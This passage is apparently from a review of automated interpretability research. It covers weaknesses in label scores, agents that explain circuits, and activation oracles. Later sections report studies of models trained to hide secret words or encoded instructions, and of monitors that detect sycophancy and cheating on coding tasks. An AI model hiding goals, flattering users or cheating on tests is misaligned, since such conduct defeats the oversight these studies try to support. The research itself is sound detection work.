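Simulation scores have a different weakness. The usual method pools the tokens from all the test excerpts and calculates one correlation. A simulator can therefore get part of its score by identifying which excerpts contain activity, even if it cannot identify which words are responsible.

A feature that fires on fruit might have activations of (0, 0, 8, 0) on the words of "Slice the mango thinly" and (0, 0, 0, 0) on those of "The train left late". A simulator that detects only that the first excerpt is about food might predict 1 for each of its words and 0 for each word of the second. It would score 0.38, although it makes the same prediction for "mango" as for the other words in that excerpt.

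Chen separates the two skills with a standard identity:

$$r = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{s\,p} + r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-s)(1-p)}$$

Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation within excerpts, after subtracting each excerpt's average, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the excerpts' real and predicted averages. The number $s$ is the share of the variation in the real activations that comes from differences between excerpts, and $p$ is the same share for the predictions. In the mango example, the predictions are constant within each excerpt, so $p = 1$ and the within-excerpt part contributes nothing. The between-excerpt part gives a score of $\sqrt{s}$, the highest that such predictions can reach.

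On 400 of OpenAI's neurons, $\sqrt{s}$ averaged 0.288. This is the average score of a predictor that knows each excerpt's true average activity but nothing about its words. GPT-4's simulator scored 0.160. No real simulator knows those averages, but a simpler rule also beats GPT-4. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five strongest excerpts first, and a rule that predicts activity on every token of those five excerpts scores 0.227. Chen found this rule after looking at the data, and GPT-4 could not have used it because it never saw the order of the excerpts. GPT-4 also had some skill at predicting activity on individual words, with a correlation of 0.143 within excerpts.

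### What remains without the shortcuts

Chen's paper also contains the best evidence against its own criticism. For 49 of the GPT-2 features, Chen cut 64-token passages from ordinary web text at random points, so that a token's position could not help the simulator. The simulator was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. It scored 0.331 with the real labels, but only 0.013 when Chen shuffled them so that each feature got a label written for a different feature. Most of the real-label score, 0.285, came from telling words apart within a passage, and only 0.045 came from telling passages apart.

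This is good evidence that the labels contain information about the features and that a model can use it. An open 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern, scoring 0.194 with real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. But the shuffled control is easy to beat, since a label only has to fit its own feature better than another feature's label does. The label "ripe mangoes" would pass this test for a feature that fires on all fruit. A correlation of 0.331 corresponds to about 11% of the variation in a feature's activity.

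Jev had scored 0.478 on Neuronpedia's cropped examples for the same 49 features. The longer passages and different mix of examples may explain some of the drop, so it is unclear how much the position of the strongest token contributed. The order of the features changed much less than the scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two sets, so a published ranking of features may be more trustworthy than the scores it is based on. Choosing between two labels for the same feature is harder. With about ten passages per feature, the best-scoring label often differed between two halves of the same test set.

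Shortcuts are a bigger risk when researchers train a scorer on this kind of data. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's cropped examples to predict which tokens a feature would fire on, and it scored 0.526 on features it had not seen. The same model trained without labels scored 0.438, or 83% as much. When Chen tested the version trained with labels on the randomly cut passages, its score dropped to 0.193.

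### Good labels for untrained networks

Even a label that passes the shuffled test may describe something that the subject model never learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomly weighted copies, which cannot produce sensible text. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote and scored labels for 100 features from each autoencoder.

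In many settings, the average fuzzing scores were similar for the trained and random networks. As a control, the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, and those scores were close to chance. So the procedure can give bad scores when there is nothing consistent to describe, but it doesn't give them to large random networks. Random versions of the smallest models scored relatively badly, and earlier work on one-layer networks had found a clear difference between trained and random weights.

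The labels for random networks can be correct. A network with random weights still responds to the same word in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. One feature in an untrained Pythia model fired on the word "papers" and was labeled as a feature for that word. The label was correct, but it gives no information about what a language model learns from training.

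Heap and colleagues did find a difference between random and trained networks that the average scores had hidden. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. Features from random networks mostly fired on one word or a few. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, and some features that fired on many different words still had labels that scored well. The test shows that a high average score does not prove that an autoencoder has found learned features, but Heap and colleagues say their results do not show that autoencoders fail to find them in trained models.

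In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) put the randomness in the autoencoder instead of the subject model. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature stands for. In the version that did best, the decoder's directions started out random and training could move them only slightly. Its labels scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. On a test that edits facts inside the model, it scored 0.73 and the normal autoencoder scored 0.72.

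I would be wary of reading this as "random features look just as interpretable".

The encoder determines which texts a label has to describe, and in that version it trained freely. The limit on the decoder was also fairly loose, since a direction could keep the required similarity of 0.8 to its random start and still have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a learned direction. When the researchers instead fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The experiment is better evidence that these scores are insensitive to a feature's direction than that autoencoders fail, and Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of the scores.

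### Explanations as hypotheses

In their "dead salmon" paper, Méloux and colleagues call for testing each explanation against an alternative hypothesis, by comparing it with what the same method finds when the claimed mechanism is absent. This matters because a result can be well above chance but no better than one from a network with random weights. In their demonstration, they ran 300 film-review sentences through a version of BERT with random weights and trained a probe (a simple classifier) on the activations. The probe could predict to some extent whether a review was positive, although the network had never learned anything about reviews.

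The right comparison depends on the claim. Shuffling the labels tests whether a label fits its own feature. Randomising all of the weights tests whether training was necessary, and randomising a single block of the network can narrow down where the effect comes from. Many of these comparisons take little compute because they don't require retraining the subject model. Twenty random versions are enough for a conventional significance test, because if the real result beats all 20, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. But with enough features, even a tiny advantage can be statistically significant, so the size of the gap matters more than the p-value.

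The paper makes an exception for exploratory work, where a label is only a lead to follow up. It also warns that beating a random network does not identify one correct explanation, because several incompatible explanations may fit the same model.

### Minimum checks

How much checking a score needs depends on what somebody wants to conclude from it.

- To claim that a label predicts when a feature fires, researchers need test texts that the explaining model has not seen. This is easy to get wrong: Chen found that the delphi library reuses 10 of its 50 active test examples from the set it shows to the explaining model. The test should include near misses and report missed cases and false alarms separately. Next to the score should be the scores for shuffled labels and for the best rule that ignores the label, on the same items. For simulation, the within-excerpt part belongs there too.
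- To claim that the label holds generally, they need to repeat the search and the test on other kinds of text.
- To claim that the subject model learned the feature, they need to run the whole procedure on a copy with random weights, and compare what the features respond to as well as their average scores.
- To claim that the model uses the feature as the label suggests, they need to change the feature's activation and check that the output changes in the predicted way, more than it does for randomly chosen features.

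The first of these checks still has no ready-made test set for fuzzing. Chen proposes marking each inactive example in the same positions as a randomly chosen active one, which would make the position and number of marks useless as clues. Chen has not yet built or scored such examples.

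## Do agents that run their own experiments give more accurate accounts?

An interpretability agent is an explaining model that runs its own experiments on the subject model. It proposes explanations, tests them and revises them based on the results, usually over several rounds. Agents seem to give somewhat more accurate accounts than models that answer in one pass. But the evidence for this is weaker than the published scores make it look, mainly because an agent's conclusions about a real model are hard to grade.

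### How an agent investigates an attention head

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the parts of a known circuit one at a time. Most of these parts are attention heads, which give every earlier token a weight and copy information from the tokens with high weights. The agent starts with 20 example prompts and some initial measurements. In each round it analyses the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses, and requests new experiments, giving a reason for each. It can also write its own prompts.

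Three tools supply most of the evidence:

- Attention patterns show how much weight a head gives to each token.
- The logit lens reads an intermediate state as words. It takes the step that normally turns the model's final numbers into next-token probabilities and applies it to the output of an earlier layer or a single head.
- Activation patching, the kind of swap between prompts that Huang and colleagues used on neurons, tests cause and effect. The agent swaps in one part's activation from another prompt and measures how the probability of the right answer changes.

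One of the circuits identifies who receives something. If a sentence says that Mary and John went to a store and ends with "John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary". The agent can test a head in the model by replacing its activation with one from a sentence about other people. If the probability of "Mary" falls, the head was raising it, and if the probability rises, the head was lowering it. If the probability doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the head may have no influence on the answer or may carry the same information in both sentences. The agent has to try other replacements to find out which.

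In one run, the agent studied head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) of GPT-2 Small. In its first measurements, the head gave 81% to 87% of its attention at the final "to" to the person who wasn't giving. The agent's hypotheses included that the head finds the recipient of a gift, that it finds anyone who isn't acting, and that it picks the name mentioned first. To separate them, the agent wrote sentences with other verbs, reversed the order of the names and added a third person. It also patched the head. It concluded that the head finds the person who has not acted and promotes that name as the next word, but does not do this for companies. The paper that first described this circuit called the head a "name mover" and gave it much the same role. The agent also wrote that the specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", but none of its experiments tested this.

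### Earlier agents

Schwettmann and colleagues at MIT had tried the idea on easier problems in *FIND* (2023), which tested early agents on functions whose structure the researchers already knew. An agent could choose inputs, such as the names of countries, see what the function returned, and describe the function. The researchers concluded that methods using only the language models of the time were unlikely to automate even high-level interpretability tasks reliably.

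Several of the same researchers then built MAIA (2024), an agent that studies image models by generating and editing pictures and watching how a unit responds. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) reports that MAIA's original code used GPT-4 with vision, and describes a successor that can write its experiments as free-form code.

### Six published circuits

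Haklay and colleagues tested whether an agent could reproduce six circuit analyses published by human experts. The analyses covered models from GPT-2 Small to LLaMA-7B and circuits with between 8 and 64 parts. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.1 explained the same parts in a single pass. This baseline received the results of the same tools on 10 prompts, including patching between randomly chosen prompts, but could not request further results. GPT-5 then judged the explanations by matching each one to one of the published descriptions for that circuit.

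The agent made 6,382 tool calls in total, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds each time it analysed a part. It was about as accurate as the baseline. Both did fairly well, but neither consistently matched the experts.

This suggests that letting the agent choose the experiments added little on this test. It doesn't show that experiments are useless, since the baseline had experimental results too. The test was also coarse, with only two published descriptions for the judge to choose between for one circuit, which compares years. An explanation that gets a head's role roughly right receives the same credit as one that also specifies when the head stops playing that role.

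### Problems with using published answers

The published answer may be wrong or incomplete. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of general text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label is therefore at best incomplete, though the head may still behave as described on the original task's prompts.

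A larger example is a circuit in LLaMA-7B that tracks which object is in which box. The published analysis described 40 heads as "value fetchers", which find the right object and pass it on. Over 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 gave the right object the most attention more than half the time. One of the 40 did so in 90% of cases and another in 2%. An agent that correctly described the second head would lose marks for disagreeing with the published analysis.

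Scoring only the final answers also leaves out how the system reached them. The agent tested whether head 9.9 responded to other verbs and to companies, while the baseline could not run tests. If both answer "name mover", they get the same score. Haklay and colleagues consider the agent's ability to test and refine its ideas an advantage, but their evaluation could not give credit for it.

The most serious problem is that the agent may have memorised the published answer. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the "Mary and John" circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads by layer and number and described their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. This wasn't obvious from the agent's behaviour, because Claude never said it recognised the task, most of its explanations did not use the published terms, and its answers still contained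 mistakes. For the circuit that tracks objects in boxes, Claude said it did not know the published findings, but it often guessed a similar algorithm from a single example.

To measure how much the systems relied on memory, the researchers mixed noise into the experimental results:

$$\text{result shown} = (1-\alpha)\times\text{real result} + \alpha\times\text{shuffled result}$$

A system that worked purely from memory would do equally well at any noise level. Both systems did much worse once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7, so they were using the evidence. Below that level they lost little accuracy, which could be because they relied partly on memory or because the real pattern was still recoverable. For example, if a head gives "Mary" 80% of its attention, then at $\alpha = 0.7$ "Mary" keeps about 24%, while a random word receives about 56%. If the random word differs from prompt to prompt, a careful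 reader could still find the real pattern by comparing several prompts. The test therefore rules out pure memorisation but cannot show how much memory helped.

### Swapping heads that supposedly do the same job

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't require a published answer. After describing the heads, both systems group them by function. If two heads in a group really have the same function, swapping their weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged.

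The researchers swap two sets of weights separately. The KQ weights determine which tokens a head attends to, and the OV weights determine what it copies from them. The distance between two heads is the average effect of the two swaps on the model's next-token probabilities:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which OpenAI used for ablation scoring. Each head then gets a silhouette score, $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is its average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a high average means the groups are tight and well separated.

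| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent (average) | One pass (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John", GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| "Mary and John", Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems did better than random grouping but, on most tasks, worse than the experts. Neither system was clearly better. In four of the five tasks, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the published ones, which is some evidence that the test measures something real, but in Pythia-160M score and agreement were almost unrelated.

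The test scores only the groups, so an agent that grouped the name movers correctly but described them as "punctuation heads" would get the same score. It also covers only attention heads. Two heads that barely affect the output would probably look interchangeable even if they did different things, while two heads with the same function in different layers might not, because they receive different inputs. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept and say it does not solve all the problems they found.

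### Gains from refining labels

Agents' results look much better for single features. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) start with a label that a model writes in one pass from the texts that most strongly activate a feature. Their agent then writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, measures the feature's activations, and revises the label up to four times. Seven metrics, including detection and fuzzing, determine which label is best.

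For one feature in Google's Gemma 2, the first label was about "knowledge and understanding" in technology and troubleshooting. The refined labels added that the text had to be in informal French. For another feature, labels as different as "coding snippets and equations" and "medical research" both did well, so the agent reported that the feature seemed to have several meanings.

A refined label came top for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These win rates alone are poor evidence that refinement improves labels, because each one-pass label competed against up to four refined ones. If all five labels were equally good, a refined label would come top 80% of the time by chance. Gemini and Claude were close to that figure, and GPT-4o mini was well below it. With GPT-4o mini, the one-pass label came top more often than the label from any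 single round of refinement. The 80% benchmark is rough, since the refined labels for a feature tend to resemble one another and some features may have had fewer than four.

The labels were revised and compared using the same metrics, which favours the refined ones. Refinement also costs more. With GPT-4o mini, it took 13 model calls instead of one and cost about $0.006 per feature, 34 times as much as a one-pass label. At that rate, refining labels for the 30 million features in the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku would cost about $180,000.

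*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison between one refined explanation and one label written in a single pass, both by GPT-5. The researchers sampled 10 features from each of four layers in each of three models. In one test, a model used the explanation to write new sentences, and the researchers counted how many strongly activated the feature. Averaged over the twelve layers, the success rate was 0.30 with single-pass labels and 0.59 with refined explanations. In a simulation test on held-out text, the average correlation rose only from 0.64 to 0.71.

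The gain of 0.07 on held-out text is probably a better guide to the improvement in accuracy than the gain on the test that involves writing text to activate the feature. The agent practises writing such text while it refines an explanation, and the test also rewards narrow explanations. For example, one feature had the one-pass label "English negative contractions using 'n't'", but the agent found that it responded to "can't" and not to "won't" or "don't". Sentences containing "can't" are easy to write, and they would activate the feature even if it also fired on something else that the explanation left out.

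Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, compare the same agent's labels before and after refinement, using a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On 100 features, the score rose from 82% to 91%, although here too the agent had refined its labels against that score. Their agent also investigates how each feature affects the output, which an agent that only tests inputs would miss. Among the features whose inputs and outputs it could both explain reliably, 71% responded to one thing and promoted something else. For example, a feature might respond to cats and make the model write "cute".

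### Why the results differ

Haklay and colleagues gave their one-pass model the results of patching and other experiments. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando gave theirs only the texts that activate a feature most strongly, so their agent had much more to add. The grading also matters, because refinement mostly adds details about when a part does and does not respond, and a judge who matches explanations to a few broad roles gives no credit for these. In Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's study, the grading favoured the agent. Memorised knowledge could also have helped both of Haklay's systems and narrowed any gap between them.

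The two results are therefore compatible. Testing a label against new text probably makes it modestly more accurate, but neither study shows that agents do better by choosing their own experiments than by running a good fixed set.

Circuits with known answers give better evidence. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 small transformers that other researchers had built to follow written programs. The program reveals what each part does, and an agent is unlikely to have memorised so many obscure circuits. Khan and colleagues ran their agent with and without the stage in which it designs interventions to test its hypotheses:

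| Model running the agent | Identified the circuit's task, with testing | Without testing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 60% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 25% | 24% |

Testing helped most when the model could run its tests successfully. GPT-5.4 wrote the best-designed tests, but only 52% of its code ran without an error, compared with 93% for Claude. These circuits have two parts on average, so the size of the gain may be different for larger circuits.

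The same study shows that a correct answer can be poor evidence of how an agent reached it. The researchers gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without telling it what steps to follow. It identified the task as often as their own agent did, but it ran a causal test in only 15 cases. In four of the others, it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model.

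Rankings can also change on a real model. On a ten-part arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, human raters judged that Claude described eight parts correctly, GPT-5.4 six and Gemini one. Gemini often concluded that a part helped produce the answer because the part's output contained signs of that answer.

### Misreading the results

Newer agents make similar mistakes. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) asked ten agents to find the best feature for a given concept, such as Portuguese text, among the 131,072 in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. The best agent, running on Kimi K3, scored 65.8 overall, while features chosen by experts scored 85.6. The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that respond to the right texts. They were much worse at finding features that change what the model writes. The highest agent score on that task was 31.5, compared with 57.8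 for the experts.

The agents often designed good experiments. Claude Opus 5 rejected a candidate feature for cats after finding that it fired more strongly on "Copycat killer" than on sentences about real cats. On the Portuguese task, the same model wrote matching Portuguese, Spanish and English sentences but chose a feature that fired more strongly on the English one (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). GLM-5.2 chose a feature for clinical symptoms that fired at 70.25 on a medical history containing no symptoms, and dismissed the response as negligible in its report. Anyone who checked the measurements could have caught either mistake, which is a good reason to publish the measurements alongside an agent's conclusions.

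## Can one model answer questions about another's activations, and does its size matter?

With an activation oracle, a researcher can insert a model's activations into the oracle's input and ask a question about the model directly, instead of turning the question into a set of experiments, as labels and agents require. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced this design in 2024 as LatentQA. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained oracles on a wider mix of tasks and tested them on models that hide something.

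### How an activation enters a prompt

1. The subject model reads a text, such as a film review, and a program records its activations at one layer, for one token or several.
2. The program writes a prompt for the oracle, with the layer number, one placeholder per activation and a question: "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. The oracle starts to process the prompt. After its second layer, the program adds each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
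4. The oracle runs its remaining layers and writes an answer.

The program rescales each activation before adding it:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, $v$ is the subject model's activation, and the double bars mean length. Suppose $h$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and $v$ is (0, 200). The program scales $v$ to (0, 5) and adds it to $h$, giving (3, 9). An activation of (0, 2) would give the same result, so the oracle receives the direction of an activation but not its size. Removing the size lets one oracle take activations from different layers without separate tuning.

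The oracle is usually a copy of the subject model with a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. Karvonen and colleagues trained the adapter on about a million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about hidden instructions. The subject model has an instruction to talk like a pirate, for instance, and the oracle has to describe the assistant's tone.
- Yes-or-no questions about a text, adapted from seven existing datasets.
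- Context prediction. From up to 20 neighbouring activations, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. Most of the examples are of this kind, because any text can supply them without human labelling.

Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion. Anthropic notes, though, that answering one question with an oracle takes more computation than producing the activation did, while running a probe takes almost none.

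### Secrets that appear nowhere in the text

The main tests used models with a secret that the researchers knew. In one, 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B had each learned to give hints about a word without saying it. The oracle had trained only on the original Gemma, and the secret word was not in the text given to the copies. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters followed encoded instructions that it would not reveal. The oracle got 59% of these right and the best earlier method got 52%, but a researcher could do better by prompting the Llama model cleverly.

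The team also ran the original model and a fine-tuned copy on the same harmless prompt, subtracted the original's activations from the copy's, and gave the oracle the difference. From the oracle's description, an auditing agent could typically identify what the copy had been trained on, such as risky financial advice. The agent did about as well as it did with a specialised method that needed tuning for each task.

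This is good evidence that oracles can extract information from activations, because the text did not contain the answers. But an oracle that finds the word 21% of the time is wrong the rest of the time, and it was not trained to express uncertainty.

### Right answers from the wrong place

Most questions about a model are harder to check than "what is the secret word?". Suppose an oracle receives the activation at the final "is" of "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and a researcher asks which state the model is representing. The answer "Texas" could come from the Texas features that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude. But the oracle could also recover "Dallas" from the activation and infer the state itself.

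Recovering the input and answering from it is called text inversion, and the context-prediction task trains oracles to do much the same thing. The other problem in this example is that the oracle can supply Dallas's location itself. Anthropic describes a subtler version, in which a model represents several facts about a user but has not inferred that the user is Irish. A capable oracle might make that inference and report it as the model's own.

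*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested for both problems, using a predecessor of activation oracles trained on the LatentQA data. Information is "privileged" if a researcher can get it from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs.

The first test, taken from earlier work, asks for facts such as a country's currency. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B that read another copy's activations answered 64% of the questions correctly, as did an ordinary copy that read only the text. With Ministral, another 8-billion-parameter model, the text-only version scored 68% and the version that read activations scored 61%.

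Next, they trained a separate model to rebuild the input text from the activations at one layer, and had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the rebuilt text. Llama averaged 64%, compared with 61% for the model that read that layer's activations directly. A good score on this test therefore can't rule out that the reader used text inversion, though the result doesn't prove that it did.

The most informative experiments used invented people, each with a favourite food, sport and so on. The researchers could then control which model knew the facts:

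- When only the subject model had learned the facts, and the people and their attributes were pure fantasy, the explaining model scored 0% on all six attributes.
- When both models had trained on this fantasy world, it averaged 24%.
- When only the explaining model had trained on it, it averaged 27%. A faithful reader should have scored zero, because the subject model had nothing to report.

The last two figures need some care because guessing would score at least 10%, given at most ten possible answers per attribute. Still, the explaining model did no better when the subject model had learned the facts than when it hadn't. In a version with realistic names and shuffled facts, the explaining model's answers matched stereotypes about the names better than the facts the subject model had learned.

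The score of zero partly reflects how hard the test was. The explaining model had to produce invented words it had never seen, and even a probe trained on these activations reached only about 25% in the version with fewer possible answers. Karvonen and colleagues later ran their own version with shuffled facts. Their open-model oracles scored about 14%, up from 5% without oracle training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 35%. The oracles recover some of the subject model's knowledge, but not enough for a researcher to rely on a single answer.

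### Vague answers, and confident wrong ones

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, tested the released oracles for the Qwen3 models on tasks closer to an auditor's work. The answers were often too vague to be wrong. When the researchers pressed for specifics, the oracles gave confident, made-up answers.

On three tasks where text inversion could not help, the oracles performed at or near chance. They could not predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it, and gave the same few numbers whatever the problem. They could not identify what was missing from an incomplete logic puzzle. They also could not reliably detect when the model had changed its answer to please the user (sycophancy) if its written reasoning did not mention the user.

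The oracles did better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. But when the researchers edited the earlier reasoning to create a different mistake, the oracles' correct answers mostly repeated keywords from the nearby text. On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle answered mostly from its own knowledge. The oracles had some successes, such as detecting a subtle edit to a model's activations before it showed in the model's writing. The paper recommends that every evaluation include a run with no activations, to show how much an oracle can answer without them.

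Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, dispute part of this. They found that Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question, which hides what they have picked up. On a sycophancy task, the original oracle's accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. But the probability it gave to "Yes" was usually higher when the model really had been sycophantic. Its AUROC was 0.83, which means that a random sycophantic case got a higher score than a random honest one 83% of the time. (Guessing gives 0.5.)

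They also improved the training. Many of the old questions were about details of a prompt that the activations might not contain, which may have taught the oracle to guess. For the new ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second half that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The team also trained on text that the subject model had written, supplied activations from five layers instead of one, and doubled the strength at which they added them.

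Together, these changes raised the chance-adjusted score on the team's benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. Answers became more specific and contained fewer made-up details, but the researchers call the gain in capability marginal and say the oracles still hallucinate frequently. Oracles trained for a single narrow task never clearly beat a simple probe. The team expects natural language autoencoders, which learn by rebuilding activations from text, to be a better starting point.

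### Does the oracle know when it is right?

An unreliable oracle would be more useful if it could flag its doubtful answers. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, compared five ways of attaching a confidence to each answer. A confidence is calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and the calibration error measures the average gap. The test was the secret-word game with 20 possible words, four oracles and 6,000 questions per method and oracle. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

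| Source of the confidence | Correct answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 41% | 0.582 | 0.516 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 41% | 0.425 | 0.812 |
| Probability of the answer word | 41% | 0.255 | 0.840 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 40% | 0.057 | 0.829 |
| Scores for each of the 20 candidate words | 65% | 0.078 | 0.940 |

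AUROC here measures how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. The written confidence scores of all four oracles were useless for this. In one example, where the secret word was "blue", the oracle's written confidence was 100% for both a right answer and a wrong one. Confidence measured by agreement among repeated samples was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

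Scoring a list of candidates raised accuracy on every oracle. In free text, nearly all the wrong answers were words such as "secret" or "password", or nothing at all, which suggests that an oracle often has more information than its written answer contains. But somebody searching for an unknown hidden goal has no such list, so repeated sampling seems the best option available. When Bauer and colleagues kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, accuracy rose from 47% to 94%, but only 19% of the questions still had an answer.

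Agreement is a good sign only if the oracle's errors vary from sample to sample. These results come from one game with one-word answers, so it is unclear how well they apply to paragraph-long answers about a model's motives.

### A larger explaining model is not automatically better

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that the quality of explanations depended more on the explaining model's similarity to the subject model than on its capability. They trained several models to label the sparse autoencoder features of Llama 3.1 8B, and an AI judge scored how closely the new labels matched reference labels from Neuronpedia. They also used simulation scores to test the models on whole activations, which the models had not seen in training.

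| Explaining model | Match with reference labels | Simulation score, whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, explaining itself | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, translation learned from scratch | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, translation trained beforehand | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| No model: copy the label of the most similar known feature | 0.59 | 0.39 |

The "translation" is a matrix that converts the small model's activations into the large model's format. When the researchers trained this matrix beforehand to align the two models' activations on the same text, the 70-billion-parameter model nearly caught up on features, so a good part of its disadvantage came from the format. But on whole activations, it still did worse than the method that copied an existing label.

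Models also had an advantage in predicting the results of experiments on themselves. After training, Qwen3-8B predicted in 64% of cases exactly how swapping in an activation from another prompt would change its output, compared with 54% for Llama 3.1 8B predicting the same changes in Qwen. The gap was wider, at 83% to 58%, when they predicted how removing a hint would change Qwen's answer to a multiple-choice question. Without training, Qwen3-8B scored 5% and 9% on the two tasks. Saying that the model is "explaining itself" is slightly loose, because the trained copy is no longer identical to the model it describes.

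*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) extends the idea to misconduct. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to play an extra role, an "observer" that answers questions about what the assistant did. The observer shares the assistant's weights and can access its activations for the whole conversation. On five tests, including sycophancy and cheating on coding tasks, it averaged an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.796 for an activation oracle. Two larger outside models, trained on the same data but reading only the transcript, scored 0.684 and 0.647.

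That gap probably overstates the benefit of access to the internals, because an outside model without this training scored 0.828. When the observer and an outside monitor could both reason before answering, they did about equally well.

Training an oracle on the same model it will interpret can also make it less accurate. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on the activations of models that were hiding a word, expecting the oracles to become specialists. For models trained to give hints, an oracle trained on the original model, before it learned to hide a word, named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model hiding a different word named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model hiding the same word only 35%. A probe could still find the word inside the failing oracle, so the information was present but missing from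 the answer, possibly because the word was in every training example and never helped the oracle tell them apart. The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse outright, but an auditor would still be wise to train the oracle on an earlier version of a suspect model, as Karvonen and colleagues did.

### A small model reading a large one

Developers may want a small, well-understood model to explain a much larger one. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that this can work. In that paper, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters learned to read activations from Llama, Gemma and Yi models with up to 34 billion. A separate trained adapter for each of these models converts its activations into something like extra words in the Qwen model's prompt.

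The answers were about equally close in meaning to the reference answers for the 34-billion-parameter model (0.377) and the 8-billion-parameter one (0.369). The 8-billion-parameter Llama scored only slightly higher, 0.379, when it read its own activations. Larger explaining models generally scored higher, from 0.323 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.388 at 14 billion, but the 8-billion-parameter version scored no higher than the 4-billion one.

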